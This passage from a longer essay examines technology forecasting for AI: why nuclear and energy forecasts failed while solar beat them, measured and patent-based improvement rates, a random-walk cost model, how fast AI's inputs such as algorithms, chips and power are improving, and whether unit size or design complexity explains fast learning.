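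The problems of nuclear power apply most directly to data centers and their electricity supply. Companies plan this capacity years ahead, using demand forecasts that could be as wrong as the AEC's, and construction could become slower and more expensive. These problems affect algorithms only indirectly, because researchers need chips. Weak demand would also affect the two milestones differently, since companies would build fewer data centers but their existing models would be just as capable.

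Safety rules could affect both milestones. Governments might restrict the training of new models after a serious accident, much as US regulators tightened the rules for reactors after Three Mile Island. They could also limit the use of AI in cars, hospitals and factories, which would delay the physical milestone even if they did not restrict training.

The physical limits on supersonic flight have no close equivalent in software. Engineers have greatly reduced the energy needed for a calculation, but a plane flying at a given speed still has to push air aside. Chips have physical limits too, though developers can partly compensate with better algorithms. A truck or robot is subject to the same friction, gravity and drag whether an AI or a person controls it.

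### Did the failed forecasts depend on cheap energy?

Hall offers a single explanation for most of the failures. American energy use per person grew by about 2% a year from the country's founding until the 1970s, then stopped growing. He calls the trend the Henry Adams Curve, after the historian who described it. Forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s assumed it would continue, so they were roughly right about technologies that needed little energy. The more energy a technology needed, the further it fell short of their forecasts. If the trend had continued for another 50 years, each American would now use about 2.7 times as much energy.

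Hall also blames regulation. In passages quoted by Overcoming Bias, he says flying cars are missing most immediately because the energy trend ended, and that it ended because officials obstruct new technology. The Roots of Progress' *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars*, a review by Jason Crawford, lists Hall's other causes, which include centralized research funding, lawsuits and a culture hostile to technology. Hall also suggests that money and talent moved into computing because it needed little energy. If so, computing succeeded partly because other technologies had stalled.

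The timing does not fit well with the theory that these forecasts failed because of a shortage of cheap energy. NASA's budget began to fall in 1966, and Congress cancelled the supersonic airliner in 1971, both before energy use per person stopped growing. Airliner speeds had leveled off after 1958. The theory can also hardly explain why nuclear power failed, since nuclear power was supposed to supply the cheap energy. The shortage might explain later failures, but the nuclear failure must have another cause, such as regulation, construction or demand.

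Flat energy use is also weak evidence of a shortage. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviews long-term forecasts of US energy use. The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo was for 201 exajoules in 2000, and the actual figure was 103. A 1979 forecast by Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices close to those of 2000 but still overestimated consumption by more than 60%, so higher prices cannot explain that error. Craig and colleagues emphasize that the economy became more efficient. People could use less energy than forecasters expected without giving up what they used it for.

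The price of energy hardly affects the price of space travel. Propellant accounts for less than 1% of the price of a launch on the Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket. Most of the money pays for the rocket and the people who build, test and launch it.

The correlation depends on judgment, because the same author decided how well each prediction had turned out. He rated home robots at 90% of what Isaac Asimov had predicted, which seems generous. Even if the correlation is real, high energy use may coincide with other obstacles. Machines that use a lot of power can do a lot of damage, so they need more testing and attract more regulation and lawsuits. These obstacles would produce the same pattern even if energy were cheap.

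According to The Roots of Progress, computing was the one recent technological revolution that needed no more power than the technology of the 1970s could provide. AI may not share that advantage, because large AI data centers need a lot of new generating capacity. But chips cost much more than the electricity to run them, so expensive power would do less harm than a long wait for a grid connection.

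### Physical technologies that beat the forecasts

Forecasts of solar power, by contrast, were too low. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, projected that the world would have 244 GW of solar capacity by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016 and had about eight times as much by the end of 2024. The agency made similar errors year after year because its main scenarios showed yearly installations leveling off, while actual installations kept rising. These scenarios assumed particular government policies, so they were not simple predictions, but the nuclear forecasts also depended on policy.

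Forecasts were many times too high for nuclear power and many times too low for solar power, though both were new ways of generating electricity. Solar panels, which factories make in huge numbers, became cheaper, while nuclear plants, which are large construction projects, became more expensive in the US. A forecaster who used "energy" as the reference class would have missed this difference.

Launch prices fell sharply too, but only after a long delay. The Space Task Group had expected a reusable shuttle to operate like an airline. The shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year, and its flights averaged about $1.5 billion each over the life of the program, or roughly $55,000 per kilogram of cargo at full capacity. In the mid-2010s SpaceX advertised the Falcon 9 at about $62 million, or around $2,700 per kilogram if the rocket carried a full load and SpaceX discarded the booster.

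Reuse did not cause most of that fall. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and first reused one in 2017. The advertised price was already low by then, and SpaceX has raised it since. Reuse probably reduced the company's costs by more than its prices, and it allowed SpaceX to launch more than 130 times in 2024. The 1969 committee was right that reusable rockets could make spaceflight more routine, but wrong about the date and the vehicle. A study that scored the committee's forecast in 2000 would have recorded it as a clear failure.

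Some improvements in space technology are harder to judge. Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, found that the working life of spacecraft exploring the Moon, planets and other bodies had doubled about every 7 years, or every 17 years for NASA-led missions since the early 1990s. But they grouped spacecraft by the year each one stopped working. A spacecraft that stopped in 1965 could not have lasted more than a few years, because nobody had launched one before the late 1950s. Some of the early growth in working life was therefore inevitable.

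Andrew Odlyzko's essay *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* notes that older transport technologies, such as railroads and cars, also spread more widely than people expected. However, many observers wrongly expected trains to replace horses. Britain's horse population kept growing until 1905, partly because people needed horses to carry goods to and from the stations.

Physical technology therefore includes several reference classes. A Mars expedition belongs with large projects that depend on one government's budget, and nuclear plants belong with large facilities that companies build on site under changing safety rules. Supersonic airliners and flying cars belong with vehicles that worked but were too expensive or too risky for wide use. Solar panels belong with mass-produced devices, for which official forecasts were far too cautious. Parts of AI resemble several of these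 classes. Data centers share features with both power plants and mass-produced equipment, and robots could follow the path of either flying cars or solar panels. We can learn little about these parts of AI from the record of Mars plans, except that a forecast can fail because the money runs out.

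## How fast do different technologies improve, and where do AI's inputs fall?

Comparing measured improvement rates can keep a forecaster from being misled by a label such as "energy", which covers both nuclear plants and solar modules. Researchers have measured these rates for several dozen technologies and used patents to estimate them for nearly all the rest. Most technologies improve by less than 15% a year, while a minority, mostly in computing and communications, improve several times faster. AI's inputs range from some of the slowest-improving technologies to at least one that improves faster than any older technology in these records.

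### Records of cost

Much of the cost data comes from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. Nagy and colleagues included a technology if its unit of output stayed the same and they could find cost and production figures for at least ten consecutive years. This gave them 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, which leaves out most changes in quality. For example, a transistor on a modern chip counts as the same unit as an individually packaged transistor from decades earlier.

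In tests of formulas for predicting costs, including Moore's law and Wright's law, the size of the error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Accuracy therefore depends much more on the technology than on the choice between the two laws.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, mostly from the same database, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Of these, 39 are chemicals or metals, and only four are electronic hardware. The chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so it mostly describes the industry before the oil crisis.

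Lafond and colleagues found the two laws about equally accurate, even though they gave Wright's law an advantage by assuming that the forecaster knew future production. Their equations show that Wright's law should do clearly better only when production growth has varied a lot.

### Records of performance

*Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) uses improvement rates for 28 technologies, based on measures that matter to buyers, such as watts per dollar for solar power. The rates range from 3% to 65% a year and average 23%. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) lists all 28. Electric motors improved by 3.1% a year, batteries by 7%, solar power by 9.5%, computer processors by 36.3% and optical communication by 65.1%. These are continuous rates, so 36.3% means performance grows by about 44% over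 a year, and 65.1% means it nearly doubles.

None of the 28 rates falls between 16% and 24%, which seems to support the idea of two separate patterns. But the fast group includes medical scanners, genome sequencing, LED lighting and industrial 3D printing, and the slow group includes sending information over electrical cables. The gap could also be a coincidence in a small sample.

### Estimates from patents

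Benson and Magee also found that patents in fast-improving fields receive more citations in their first three years. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) used a related pattern to estimate rates for technologies that nobody had measured. The US patent office used to sort patents under two classification systems. The researchers treated each overlap between a class in one system and a class in the other as a possible technology, and kept those with at least 100 patents. The resulting 1,757 technologies cover 97% of the roughly 5 million patents they examined from 1976 to 2015.

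They then calculated each patent's centrality, which measures how often it lies on a chain of citations connecting earlier patents to later ones. Using 30 technologies with known rates, they fitted this equation:

estimated rate = e^(6.22X − 4.97) × a small statistical correction

Here X is the average centrality of a technology's patents, on a scale from 0 to 1. An increase of 0.1 in X multiplies the estimated rate by about 1.9.

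The average estimated improvement rate is 19% a year, but more than 60% of technologies improve by less than 12.5%. Only 201 technologies, or 11%, improve faster than computer chips. The slowest include candles, tool handles and clothes hangers. The fastest 20 all involve software, led by the management of computer networks at 229% a year. As a continuous rate, that would mean nearly a tenfold improvement every year.

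The estimates for software are the least certain. None of Benson and Magee's 28 technologies improved by more than 65% a year, so the fastest software estimates are far above any rate they measured. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely measured software performance over long periods, which makes these estimates hard to check.

Even for ordinary machines, the method can be wrong by a factor of two or three. It gives 14% for combustion engines, compared with a measured rate of 5.7%, and 8.8% for electric motors, compared with 3.1%, although the definitions differ somewhat. It can also fail when companies change how they use patents. Barry and colleagues could correctly predict the growth in hybrid corn yields from patents only by leaving out those filed from 2008 onward. The estimates are therefore better for ranking technologies than for predicting how fast any one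 will improve.

### A random walk with drift

An improvement rate is more useful if the forecaster knows how far the future could depart from it. Farmer and Lafond estimate this by treating cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and n(t) is that year's random shock. The typical size of the shocks is K, their standard deviation. Applying the equation year after year gives:

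y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)

In this model, the effect of every past shock persists. If a shortage raises a product's price by 20%, the forecasts for all later prices are 20% higher than they would have been. In a forecast from a standard trend line, the price instead returns to the line.

To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond take the average yearly change over the past m years and extend it τ years into the future. The average depends only on the first and last costs in the period, so an unusual year at either end can distort it. If the size of the shocks is known, the expected squared error is:

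K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks. The second, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated drift, which adds up every year. The second term is larger when the forecast covers more years than the data.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting (forecasting from past dates), as Nagy and colleagues did. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on the previous five yearly changes in cost. The errors grew with the time horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

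A bad year tended to be followed by another, so Farmer and Lafond added 0.63 of the previous year's shock to each new one, and the model then matched the errors well. However, they chose 0.63 to produce this match, and estimates from the individual cost records were only about 0.25. The match is still informative because the same value worked for horizons from 1 to 20 years.

Forecasts became more accurate as they used more past data, up to the 16 years tested. This suggests that improvement rates were fairly stable, since old data would otherwise have made the forecasts worse. More than 11 years ahead, technologies improved slightly more slowly than the model predicted, although there was less data for these forecasts.

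### A ten-year forecast for transistors and aluminum

Transistors and aluminum have records of similar length in Farmer and Lafond's data but improve at very different rates. For transistors, μ is −0.50, K is 0.24 and there are 37 yearly changes. A ten-year forecast therefore has an expected squared error of 0.24² × (10 + 100/37), or about 0.73. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.86, which rises to 1.15 after the correction for related shocks. A 95% band extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, a factor of 9.5 above or below the central forecast. The same calculation for aluminum gives a factor of 2.1.

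| | Transistors | Aluminum |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly change in the logarithm of cost (μ) | −0.50 | −0.02 |
| Size of yearly shocks (K) | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Central forecast after ten years | 148 times cheaper | 18% cheaper |
| 95% band | 16 to 1,400 times cheaper | 61% cheaper to 73% more expensive |

The future price of a transistor is much less certain than that of aluminum, but it will certainly fall, and it is easier to predict when it will reach a given level. A factor of 9.5 is about four and a half years of progress at the transistor's rate of improvement, whereas a factor of 2.1 is about 37 years at aluminum's.

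This contrast is unusually large because transistors improved more steadily than most fast technologies. Across all 53 technologies, the size of the shocks is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the improvement rate. On that basis, the ten-year band for a typical technology with a drift of −0.50 is about 7 or 8 years of progress either way, compared with more than 16 years for one with a drift of −0.02. This may be one reason forecasts with dates attached have done better for computing, since a forecaster can misjudge the price of computation by a factor of ten and still be only a few years off.

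### Coal, nuclear power and solar modules

Technologies within one industry can improve at very different rates, as Farmer and Lafond's comparison of coal, nuclear power and solar modules shows. Adjusted for inflation, coal costs about as much as it did in 1890 and nuclear electricity has become more expensive, but the price of solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013 (in 2013 dollars).

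The three records are not quite comparable, because the coal record covers only fuel, the nuclear record covers the full cost of generating power, and the solar record covers only modules, which are one part of a solar plant. But the large difference in trends still matters. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal power, and a typical plant turns about a third of the coal's energy into electricity. Doubling that efficiency would halve the fuel cost, and the cost of solar modules falls by about as much in seven and a half years.

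Over a decade or so, the improvement rate can matter more than the starting price. Farmer and Lafond compared solar modules at their 2013 price with a hypothetical competitor that cost a third as much but was not getting cheaper. Using their model, they expected solar to become cheaper than the competitor after about 11 years, and they estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

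### Current rates for AI's inputs

Algorithms improve fastest. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency in the Rosetta Stone study. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated a threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They looked at models that anyone can download and run, because competition should keep prices for these close to cost, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The two figures can differ because a developer can cut the cost of training a model without cutting the cost of running it by as much.

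Changes in the price of a fixed AI capability reflect better algorithms, cheaper chips and changes in profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running models on benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance) and found that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that the price fell 13-fold a year across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

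Roodman and Bye also report that this price has fallen six times as fast as the price of computation, 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries, and 54 times as fast as that of electricity in the century before 1973. These ratios make sense only on a logarithmic scale, where they imply that computation became about 35% cheaper each year, batteries 13% and electricity 5%. A 35% annual fall in price means performance per dollar rises by about 50% a year, close to the 44% measured for processors.

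The rate for chips also depends on what people use them for. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the total capacity of AI chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for basic calculations grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth from companies buying more chips. The figures differ because running an agent also depends on memory and communication between chips.

There is much less evidence on how fast data center construction costs change. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership. These figures come from a single year, so they do not show whether construction is getting cheaper. The patent-based estimates put improvement in two building technologies, measuring gauges and drainage, at a little over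 3% a year, but these technologies may have little effect on the cost of a data center.

Evidence on the power supply is also indirect. The 5% yearly fall in electricity prices ended half a century ago, and current costs depend on the source. Farmer and Lafond found no statistically significant fall in the cost of efficient gas-fired power plants or onshore gas pipelines, but they had only 10 and 14 years of data. The closest figure for the grid is the 14.9% yearly improvement in electricity transmission, one of Benson and Magee's 28 technologies. That figure measures the technology's performance, but a data center developer also needs to know transformer prices and delivery times.

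The table converts these figures to the time it takes for cost to halve or performance to double.

| Input or outcome | Yearly change | Time to halve or double | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed benchmark score | Falls 13-fold | About 3 months | Roodman and Bye |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score | Falls 5- to 10-fold | 4–5 months | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Computation needed to train a model | Falls 6-fold | Under 5 months | Ho and colleagues |
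| Computation needed to run a model | Falls 3-fold | 8 months | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Chip performance per dollar | Rises about 50% | 20 months | Derived from Roodman and Bye |
| Performance of electricity transmission | Rises about 15% | Under 5 years | Barry and colleagues |
| Price of solar modules | Falls about 10% | 7 years | Farmer and Lafond |
| Price of electricity before 1973 | Falls about 5% | 15 years | Derived from Roodman and Bye |
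| Data center construction cost | Unclear | Unclear | Epoch AI gives a cost for one year |

AI's inputs improve at different rates. Chips improve at a rate typical of computing technologies, and algorithms improve faster. Electricity has improved slowly, except where it comes from sources such as solar. How these rates combine depends on how easily developers can replace inputs that improve slowly with ones that improve quickly.

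### Is a benchmark score like a watt of solar power?

The price of a fixed benchmark score is not comparable to a unit cost like dollars per watt, because a watt is equally useful in any year, while a score that was impressive in 2023 may be of little use to a customer in 2026. Buyers often move to better models, which may be larger and produce more text before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running their benchmarks stayed level or rose over time, even though the price of any given score fell quickly.

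The price of achieving a given test score also falls unevenly. Roodman and Bye found that it falls 75-fold a year when models first reach the score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, or 725 times less. Extending that rate for a decade would be a mistake, because the price of the same score is likely to fall more slowly over time.

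The rate of price decline also depends on the level of performance. In the study by Gundlach and colleagues, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores on the science test but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Their main estimate includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When they included all models, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two. For software engineering, they had only 21 price observations, too few to rule out no decline.

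Prices can also fall for reasons other than better technology. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be paying part of their customers' bills. But a constant subsidy would not make prices fall year after year. If companies charged the full cost at first and half of it three years later, a 13-fold yearly fall in price would still mean a roughly tenfold yearly fall in cost.

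Evidence that does not depend on what AI companies charge also shows that the fall in cost is real, even if the 13-fold figure is too uncertain to use in a long-range forecast. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip were at most about a year behind the most capable models. People who run these models pay for their own hardware and electricity, so a subsidy cannot explain why this level of performance became cheap.

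### Short records and missing failures

The AI records are also very short. Gundlach and colleagues had price data from April 2024 to late 2025, and *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) gives the 13-fold figure for the period since 2023. Both records fall short of the ten-year minimum that Nagy and colleagues set. Rougher evidence suggests prices have fallen at a similar rate since November 2021. But even with five yearly changes, uncertainty about the drift would add twice as much to the squared error of a ten-year forecast as future shocks would. With only three, Farmer and Lafond's formula does not work, because there is too little data to estimate the size of the shocks.

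AI's rate is also outside the range on which they tested their model. The fastest-improving technology in their data was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Their error bands may not apply to something that gets cheaper by a factor of 13 a year.

The older records are longer but leave out many failures. A product that companies abandoned after six years could not meet the ten-year minimum. Farmer and Lafond removed another 13 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen. These included six of the original collection's ten energy technologies, among them nuclear power, whereas all four kinds of electronic hardware stayed in. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies. But someone forecasting the cost of a new power source cannot know in advance that it will improve, so a forecast based on these records will have error bands that are too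 narrow and will overestimate the speed of progress.

The same problem may affect the 28 performance records. According to *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, Benson and Magee searched articles, magazines and industry reports for long data series, which people are probably more likely to publish about technologies that are improving. Benson and Magee checked for selection bias by repeatedly splitting the 28 technologies into two random halves, and the strongest links between patents and improvement rates held up. But this test could not detect a bias that affected all 28. The median rate for the 28 is about 15%, compared with about 12% for the curve Singh and colleagues fitted to their much wider set, which suggests a moderate bias toward fast technologies.

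AI price data has its own selection problem. Researchers can track the price of a score only after some model has reached it, so the averages leave out tasks that no AI system can do. The data can therefore help predict how soon an existing ability will become cheap, but not when AI will first be able to do something new, and the software milestone depends on both.

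## Does the size of the unit explain which technologies improve quickly?

Solar panels and nuclear reactors both produce electricity, but panels have become much cheaper and American reactors more expensive. A popular explanation is unit size, meaning the cost and physical scale of the smallest piece that people build and use as a whole. A typical panel produces about 300 watts, and a large reactor about a billion. Energy technologies with smaller units tend to get cheaper faster, but the relationship is loose and may be partly due to simpler designs, standard products and large factories.

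### Why small units could improve faster

Engineers often can't tell whether a new design works until someone has built and used it. According to Climateer's *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?*, a nuclear plant can take ten years from the first feasibility study to startup, so testing an idea can take that long. But Aris (2025) reports in *China powers ahead in nuclear while US reactor ambitions stall* that Chinese companies complete reactors in as little as five years. Solar manufacturers can change their panels much more often.

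The table shows how much this could matter over 20 years if a manufacturer introduces a new panel design every year and each new design of a panel or a reactor cuts its cost by 10%.

| Technology | Years per design | Designs in 20 years | Total fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant | 10 | 2 | 19% |
| Nuclear plant at the fastest Chinese pace | 5 | 4 | 34% |
| Solar panel | 1 | 20 | 88% |

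China had 26 reactors under construction in December 2025. Building many at once helps less than it might seem to, because if a problem appears only when the first one starts up, it may be too late to fix the others cheaply.

Small units also put less money at risk. *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* (Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan, 2020) points out that manufacturers of small, mass-produced products can scrap a bad design early. A utility that has spent billions of dollars on a reactor will find it much harder to abandon. Small products also tend to have shorter lives, so their owners replace them with newer designs more often.

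The traditional argument for large units is that they need less labor and material for the same output. Sweerts and colleagues cite work by Dahlgren and others suggesting that cheap automation has weakened the labor part of this argument. Small units can also benefit from scale, since companies can make them in large factories and install them in large groups.

Wright's law implies that part of the advantage of small units is temporary. One gigawatt takes one large reactor or about 3.3 million solar panels, so by the time the solar industry installs its first gigawatt, its cumulative production has doubled nearly 22 times. But going from one gigawatt to two is a single doubling for both the solar and nuclear industries. After the early years, small units improve faster only if producers learn more from each doubling or if production doubles more often.

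### How strong is the relationship?

*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compares energy technologies ranging from household devices to power plants. It calls technologies "granular" if their units are small, cheap and easy to replicate, and "lumpy" if they are large, expensive and hard to divide. It places technologies on a continuous scale between the two, using either the power or the price of one unit as the measure.

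Technologies with cheaper units spread faster. Unit cost explained 22% of the variation in how long technologies took to grow from 1% to 50% of their market. Unit size explained 33% of the variation in learning rates (the percentage fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production in Wright's law). The figure was still 33% when Wilson and colleagues counted units instead of total capacity and removed the savings from making each unit bigger. These percentages correspond to correlations of about 0.47 for adoption speed and 0.57 for learning rates.

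The samples were small, with about 35 technologies for adoption, 31 for the ordinary learning rate and 15 for the adjusted one, judging by the reported statistics. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only two variables at a time, so they did not account for other influences such as profitability. Cars were an exception, because they are fairly small units but spread slowly, as they required new roads and changes in how people lived.

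Sweerts and colleagues found a similar pattern in published learning rates for 41 energy technologies. Each tenfold reduction in unit size went with a learning rate about 1.5 percentage points higher. On their fitted line, technologies with units below 10 kilowatts have learning rates above 17%, and those with units above 100 megawatts have rates below 11%. If two technologies started at the same price, then after 20 doublings the one with a learning rate of 11% would cost about four times as much as the one with a rate of 17%.

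But unit size explained only 22% of the variation, and the two studies probably share some of their data. Much of the pattern could reflect differences between kinds of technology. Products that use energy, such as air conditioners, had an average learning rate of 20%, compared with 10% for those that supply it. The two technologies with the largest units, hydroelectric power and pumped hydroelectric storage, had the lowest learning rates. Hydropower is also more than a century old, and builders may have used many of the best sites first.

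### Components that affect one another

A technology could also improve slowly because changing one part means changing many others. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, studied this with a mathematical model. They imagine a technology made of n components, each with its own cost. A change to any component affects d components, including itself. An attempt at improvement works as follows:

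1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for that component and the others it affects.
3. Keep the changes only if the combined cost of those components falls.

After many attempts, the cost of the whole technology follows this relationship:

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here t is the number of attempts, and γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single component. If γ is 1 and the components are independent (d = 1), cost halves each time the number of attempts doubles. With the same γ, each doubling reduces cost by 29% if each change affects two components, 21% if it affects three, and only 7% if it affects ten.

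Technologies with linked components improve more slowly because those components have to improve together. Suppose each change to a component gives it a random cost between 0 and 1, and engineers have already reduced each component's cost to 0.1. A change to an independent component has a 10% chance of making it cheaper. If three components are linked, so that changing one changes all three, the chance of lowering their combined cost is only 0.45%.

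The number of components, n, does not affect the long-run rate of improvement, although a technology with more components takes longer to reach that rate. A chip with billions of transistors could therefore improve quickly if each change affects few other parts. If some components are connected to more parts than others, the slowest to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost and limits how quickly the whole technology improves. Progress then comes in occasional jumps, when someone improves that component.

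Unit size does not appear in the model. It could still matter because companies that produce small units can make more attempts to improve them, but how much those attempts help depends on how the parts interact. The model is also a simplification, since real engineers do not search at random and can redesign a product so that its parts affect one another less.

In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, Basnet and Magee (2017) used patents to test McNerney and colleagues' prediction. For each of 27 technologies, they took about 100 highly cited patents and counted six words that often describe conflicts between parts, such as "prevent", "fail" and "overcome". Technologies with fewer of these words improved faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so the count explained about 31% of the variation. Aircraft and electricity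 transmission had the highest counts, while CT scanners had the lowest. CT scanners are large, expensive machines, so unit size alone would have given a misleading prediction for them.

Word counts are a crude measure of how parts interact, and the choice of words may have favored chips. Basnet and Magee dropped the word "parasitic", which described an interaction in 97% of the cases they checked, because it never appeared in the patents for 12 of the technologies. It appeared often in chip patents, so dropping it probably made the parts of chips seem to interact less than they do.

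Low power is another reason to expect chips to have fewer interactions than engines. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who argues that the parts of a high-power machine have to match one another for it to work efficiently, so changing one often means changing its neighbors. High power also causes side effects such as heat, which designers must control. Chips process information using very little power, so designers can waste some of it by deliberately mismatching the parts to keep them from disturbing one another. This may help explain why computing improved faster than transport and energy. But a modern AI chip uses about a kilowatt, and engineers pack dozens into one rack, so they increasingly face the power and cooling problems of large machines.

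### Complexity and customization

In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, Malhotra and Schmidt (2020) add a second obstacle, the need to adapt a technology to each place or customer. They reviewed published learning rates and sorted technologies on a three-by-three grid of design complexity and customization. According to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020), they compared 12 low-carbon technologies.

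They expect simple, standardized products such as solar panels to become cheaper fastest. Technologies that are very complex or highly customized should improve slowest, especially those that are both, such as nuclear plants. Cars and wind turbines are of intermediate complexity. Insulating an existing building requires no complex technology, but lessons from one house may not apply to the next.

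In Roberts's podcast interview *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt suggested a practical test of complexity, which is to count how many other components you have to change when you replace one. A phone has many parts, but a manufacturer can install a larger battery of the same voltage without redesigning the rest. Longer blades on a wind turbine, however, put more strain on the whole machine.

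Schmidt also said that some complexity in manufacturing seems to help. A stone axe takes only a few steps to make, which leaves little to improve. Making a solar panel takes hundreds of steps, and manufacturers have saved a lot of money by cutting silicon into thinner slices and wasting less of it. Technologies may improve fastest when the product is simple and the production line is complicated.

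The grid is useful for rough comparisons. Schmidt thinks it can distinguish a learning rate of 10–12% from one of 20–25%, but not 12% from 15%. It is weak evidence about causes, because twelve technologies are too few to test a grid of nine squares, and Malhotra and Schmidt already knew which ones had become cheaper when they sorted them. They call for more systematic ways to measure complexity and customization.

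A technology's position on the grid can also change. Wind turbine manufacturers once made many different designs for local conditions, but later developed standard models with small variations. Malhotra warned that setting a standard too early can prevent better designs from emerging.

### Can large units improve quickly?

Nuclear plants are the standard example of large units that fail to get cheaper, but strict regulation could explain their record equally well. Comparing countries helps because reactors are large everywhere. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, found that construction costs in China had halved since 2000. They credit standard designs and a gradual effort to develop domestic suppliers. Large units therefore do not have to become more expensive. But halving over about 25 years is a fall of only about 3% a year, much slower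 than for solar modules.

Some technologies improved because their units became larger. Wilson and colleagues report that building bigger plants explains almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of US coal power between 1908 and 1970.

Wind power is a more surprising case, because its cost fell as turbines grew. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) presents it as a success for modular technology, since companies make turbines in factories and only assemble them on site. In *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology*, Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of building more turbines from the effect of building bigger ones. For onshore wind, each doubling in the number of turbines cut the cost per kilowatt by 4.7%, while each doubling in their size cut it by 13.5%. Turbines grew about a hundredfold, which at that rate would by itself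 have cut the cost by more than 60%.

However, gains of this kind eventually run out because materials, transport and construction methods limit how large a unit can become. Pratama and colleagues warn that forecasters who extend the trend past that point will expect too much.

Large factories complicate the argument further. Wilson and colleagues attribute more than a third of the fall in solar module costs between 2001 and 2012 to tenfold increases in factory output. So solar panels, though small, became cheaper partly because large factories made them.

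Chips are the extreme case of a small product made in a large factory. The unit that matters most for learning is probably the wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips. A factory processes huge numbers of wafers, so engineers can adjust a step and soon see the result, without building a new factory each time. The size of the factory matters more for how quickly the industry can expand.

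### Sorting the layers of AI

The table ranks parts of AI by the approximate size of one unit. Its predictions of how quickly cost or performance will improve are based only on unit size.

| Layer | Size of one unit | Predicted improvement | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a model | Almost free to make | Very fast | Price of a fixed benchmark score |
| Chip | About 1 kilowatt | Fast | Performance per dollar |
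| Server rack | 100 kilowatts or more | Fairly fast | Price of the rack without its chips, per unit of computation |
| Data center hall | Tens of megawatts | Moderate | Cost and construction time of successive halls |
| Gigawatt campus | About $38 billion | Slow | Cost per megawatt of campuses by the same developer |
| Power plant | From 300 watts for a solar panel to over a gigawatt for a reactor | Fast for solar, slow for gas and nuclear | Cost per kilowatt of new plants |
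| Transmission line | Often hundreds of kilometers | Slow | Cost per kilometer and years to complete |
| Chip factory | Billions of dollars | Slow | Cost and construction time of successive factories |

The order roughly matches the measured rates for algorithms, chips and power sources, but size alone predicts much smaller differences between them. On the line Sweerts and colleagues fitted to energy technologies, a chip would have a learning rate of about 19%, a server rack 15% and a gigawatt campus 9%. At 19%, chipmakers would have to double their cumulative output about twice a year to produce the actual 50% yearly rise in performance per dollar. Their output has not grown nearly that fast over the long run, so most of the improvement must have another cause, such as smaller transistors.

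The figure for a model copy is also misleading on its own. A company can replace all its copies quickly, but creating a better model may require a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers reduce the risk by testing ideas in smaller runs first, so it matters a great deal how well those runs predict the result of a large one. Although every copy is the same, a company that uses one may have to adapt it to its own records, software and staff, which makes deployment more like insulating old houses.

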